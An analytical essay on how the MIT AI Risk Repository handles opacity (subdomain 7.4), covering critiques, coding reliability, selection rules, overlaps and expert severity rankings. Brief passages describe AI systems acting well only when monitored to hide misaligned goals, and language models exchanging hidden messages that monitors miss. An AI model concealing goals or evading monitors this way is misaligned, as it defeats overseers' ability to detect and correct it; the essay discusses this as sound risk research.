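Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that lists of AI risks "are not neutral". Institutions build these lists for their own purposes, they say, and the vocabulary affects which harms people notice and who has to act. They name the MIT repository as an academic example, but they object to AI risk taxonomies in general, not to how this one handles opacity. They worry most about treating risk as a property of the model, because that favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies.

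*Naming the unseen*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is more favourable. It calls the repository a "meta-framework", which combines existing lists instead of adding another. Combining lists does dilute the interests of any single institution, as long as none contributes too much. IBM is the largest contributor to 7.4, with six of the 41 entries. Domino and Weedon cite IBM's atlas as an example of a company taxonomy that serves operational needs, and IBM's concern with missing documentation fits that description, since a company can write the documents itself. IBM therefore has some influence on 7.4, but it is limited because the other 35 entries come from elsewhere.

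The complaint about accountability mostly fails, because the short definition of 7.4 mentions the difficulty of holding people accountable. The complaint about remedies is stronger. Jess Graham's long description of 7.4 deals mainly with users and regulators, and a rejected loan applicant is neither. Slattery and colleagues mention automated decisions that are "opaque and difficult to challenge" in 5.2, on the loss of human agency, and they mention people left without recourse in 6.5. Someone who reads only 7.4 will learn little about how opacity harms people whom a system judges but who never use it.

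### Reliability of the coding

Slattery and colleagues concede that having a second person extract and code the risks would have reduced the chance of bias or error. They also say they have not tested whether people outside the team would put new risks in the same categories. They checked their choice of documents more thoroughly. Two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, and later on all the full texts they both read, which were a tenth of the total.

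For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), outside researchers hand-sorted 300 harms reported in the news and compared the results with those of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They used the repository's seven broad domains but not its subdomains. Opacity (7.4) and poor reliability (7.3) belong to the same domain, so the study couldn't test whether coders can tell them apart.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the repository with real incidents and with the risks that developers list in model cards, the documents that describe a model and its limits. The researchers had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This procedure measures how consistent the model's classifications are. For the repository's own entries, the researchers reused the MIT labels, including any mistakes in them.

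The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses an automated classifier for its tracker of AI incidents. The Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* says that this classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The Initiative promises an article on the subject but gives no figure, and if the two experts often disagree, the classifier often disagrees with the consensus too. The claim also concerns news reports of incidents, which differ from the headings and definitions in a risk framework.

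Even high overall agreement between coders could hide substantial disagreement about a category as small as 7.4. If two coders each assigned 41 of the 1,506 coded entries to it but had only 26 in common, they would disagree about 30 entries and agree about the other 1,476, or 98%. Yet more than a third of each coder's list would be missing from the other's. A useful test would have to report agreement for 7.4 separately.

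Until someone runs that test, the published counts give some idea of how much errors could matter. Thirteen of the 22 documents in 7.4 have only one entry there, so recoding that entry would remove the document from the subdomain. If a second coder moved three such entries elsewhere, the share of documents would fall from 30% to 26%. The finding that a substantial minority of frameworks list opacity would still hold. Fine comparisons with subdomains of similar size might not, nor might the figures on causes. The black-box entries by TC260 and G'sell already show how much those figures depend on one reader's judgement.

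### Work that the selection rules left out

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. The effect on 7.4 is unknown. Some foreign work gets in through English versions, such as the framework from the Chinese committee TC260, but governments and companies do not translate everything.

The rule excluding documents about a single category of risk affects opacity more directly. Even a thorough taxonomy of the ways AI systems are hard to explain could not qualify. The team added this rule after registering the study plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. Another rule excluded frameworks for a single sector, such as medicine, although Graham names medicine as one of the fields where opacity matters most. The team advises readers with a narrow interest to use specialised taxonomies as well.

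The rule makes sense for counting how many documents mention opacity. Every taxonomy of explainability problems includes opacity, so admitting such papers would have raised the share of documents that mention it without showing that people who write general lists of risks worry about it. The rule also excluded work devoted only to bias. The rule does more damage to the content of 7.4, because the description draws on people who mention opacity in passing rather than people who study it.

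The team did not apply the rule entirely consistently, however. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond and colleagues, has entries in just one subdomain, 7.6, which covers the same subject as the paper. It could qualify as a broad document because it covers several dangers, including conflict and collusion between systems. An equally detailed taxonomy of opacity, with separate headings for unexplained decisions, untraceable data and trade secrets, could qualify for the same reason. Subdomains 7.4 and 7.6 each hold about 3% of all entries, although 7.6 appears in only 7% of documents. One specialised paper could therefore have changed the size of 7.4 considerably.

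### Overlap with other subdomains

Slattery and colleagues observe that many earlier taxonomies put completeness ahead of clear boundaries between categories. Their own Domain Taxonomy does the same. Giving each entry a single subdomain prevents double counting, but it undercounts a subject like opacity that overlaps with many others.

Opacity also comes up in the descriptions of at least two subdomains besides 5.2 and 6.5. Under 3.2, the authors describe personalised AI content as more opaque than older recommendation systems, and therefore more likely to trap people in "filter bubbles". Under 7.6, they report that advanced language models can exchange hidden messages that equally capable monitoring systems fail to detect, which is a transparency problem because people cannot read the messages.

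The largest overlap is probably with 6.5, "Governance failure", and the published tables can be used to set a rough upper limit on its effect. Twenty documents have an entry in 6.5, and ten of those have none in 7.4. If all ten raised opacity in their 6.5 entries, the share of documents that raise it would increase from 30% to 43%. The true figure is likely to be well below 43%, since many entries in 6.5 concern slow legislation or unclear liability. The overlap could therefore make opacity look somewhat rarer than it is, but correcting for it would not make opacity one of the most common risks.

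### A harm, or a condition for harm

Opacity is dangerous because it makes other failures harder to notice and repair. A lack of smoke alarms is dangerous in much the same way, since it doesn't start a fire but will probably let one do more damage.

Whether that makes it a risk depends on the definition. Slattery and colleagues use one from the Society for Risk Analysis, under which an AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. A neural network's complexity is a standing condition, so it does not meet this definition by itself. Opacity does make some unfortunate occurrences more likely, such as a doctor acting on a wrong diagnosis because nobody could check the reasoning. Subdomain 7.4 meets the definition of risk because its description includes consequences of this kind. The team discarded 87 items that did not fit the definition,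 including a heading on regulation that did not explain how regulation was itself a risk. An entry that said only that models are complex should be discarded for the same reason.

Judging by the source documents, several authors see opacity as a cause of risk. Steimers and Schneider called their paper *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Gipiškis and colleagues used "risk sources" in their title, and Schnitzer and colleagues wrote about hazards. These three documents supply eight of the 41 entries. Another of the team's late rules excluded documents focused on sources of risk, yet Steimers and Schneider's paper was one of the four the team used to check whether its search worked. In practice, the team rejected abstract discussions of where risk comes from and kept concrete lists of sources.

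Like opacity, competition between developers (6.4) and weak regulation (6.5) are conditions that cause harm through other failures. The repository describes its Domain Taxonomy in one place as covering "consequent harms" and in another as covering "hazards and harms", and only the second description fits these subdomains.

The objection therefore doesn't justify removing 7.4, but it affects how people should use the subdomain. A company that treats the 24 subdomains as a checklist might assess opacity only once, as a separate item. It would learn more by asking, for each of the other subdomains, whether anyone could detect and explain that failure. The repository offers little help with this because it doesn't record how risks interact, a limitation its authors acknowledge.

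A lack of transparency may cause harm even when nothing else goes wrong. If a bank correctly refuses a loan but cannot give a reason, the applicant loses the chance to contest the decision or to do better next time. Anyone who believes people have a right to reasons will consider that loss a harm in itself. Domino and Weedon argue for putting rights at the centre of the discussion, and on that approach 7.4 contains at least one such harm.

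### Hidden goals

The definition of 7.4 leaves out one of the main reasons AI safety researchers want to see inside models. If a misaligned system behaves well only when it detects monitoring, it will pass tests of its behaviour despite being misaligned. Examining its internal workings might reveal the misalignment, if interpretability methods were good enough.

Slattery and colleagues put this danger under 7.1. The closest phrase in the definition of 7.4 is "the inability to identify and correct errors", which fits poorly because a system that conceals its goals may make no visible errors. The other consequences in the definition fit even less well. For example, users who mistrust an unexplained answer know that they lack an explanation, but people deceived by a system may be confident that they understand it.

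Coders had a reasonable basis for separating 7.1 from 7.4, since an entry about a system with its own goals fits most naturally in 7.1. The division also helps explain why no entry in 7.4 has an intentional cause. In 7.1, 51% of entries describe an AI system acting intentionally, so coders probably put entries about deliberate concealment by a system there.

The source documents often leave out the connection too. Of the 35 documents with an entry in 7.1, 21 have none in 7.4, so most frameworks that list misaligned goals do not list opacity as a separate risk. Readers who search by category could therefore miss the connection. For example, a research funder who opened 7.4 to learn why interpretability matters would find reasons to do with trust, audits and corrections, but could miss the argument that it may be needed to detect a dangerous system.

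### Severity

The repository's counts measure how often authors list opacity, not how likely or harmful it is. Several members of the team have since tried to rank the risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on the 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can change their answers.

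Opacity did not make the top five in the published rankings. The five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their averages ranged from 3.49 down to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so 7.4 scored no higher than 3.44. It may not be far behind, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. It was also not among the five risks that experts most often chose as a top-three concern, the fifth of which was chosen by 21.6% of them.

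The same experts gave every subdomain at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Only five subdomains stayed above 10%, and 7.4 was not one of them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe such numbers as averages of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the estimates, because catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The warning is especially relevant to opacity, because an unexplained system could hardly kill a million people except through some other failure that has its own subdomain.

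Opacity's lower position may be due more to its definition than to its being a condition and not a direct harm, since competitive dynamics is also a condition and tied for the highest score. The experts worked from the repository's descriptions, and the one for 7.4 omits both company secrecy and hidden goals. An expert who feared a deceptive system would have recorded that fear under misalignment, to which the panel gave about a 17% chance of catastrophe without new precautions.

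The survey is also not fully independent of the frameworks behind 7.4. Gipiškis, Sherman and Eisenberg wrote source documents with entries in 7.4 and also co-authored the survey paper. Many of the paper's co-authors served on the panel.

Opacity makes up an even smaller share of recorded incidents. An automated classifier used an earlier version of the MIT categories to sort 988 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. It placed 261 in domain 7, including 253 in 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight incidents, or 0.8% of the 988, for 7.4 and the rest of the domain combined. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's more recent *AI Incident Tracker*, 22% of reported incidents are in domain 7, and the initiative notes that the overwhelming majority of these fall under 7.3.

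This is weak evidence that opacity is harmless. Incident reports describe events, so if a self-driving car swerves into a barrier, the classifier will probably choose 7.3 even if the engineers never find out why the car swerved. Reporting is also voluntary, and according to a slide in NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps*, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Opacity probably makes this worse, since an applicant whom a system wrongly rejects without explanation may never learn there was anything to report.

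The MIT AI Risk Initiative's newest collection, *AI Risk Mitigations*, covers 2,206 proposed measures from 47 frameworks. The team used a language model to help classify the measures by the risk they address, among other things. The collection's overview gives no total for 7.4. A total would show how often authors propose measures against opacity, but not how many organisations use them or whether they work. The team again excluded documents about a single risk, so a framework devoted to methods for explaining AI decisions could not contribute any measures.
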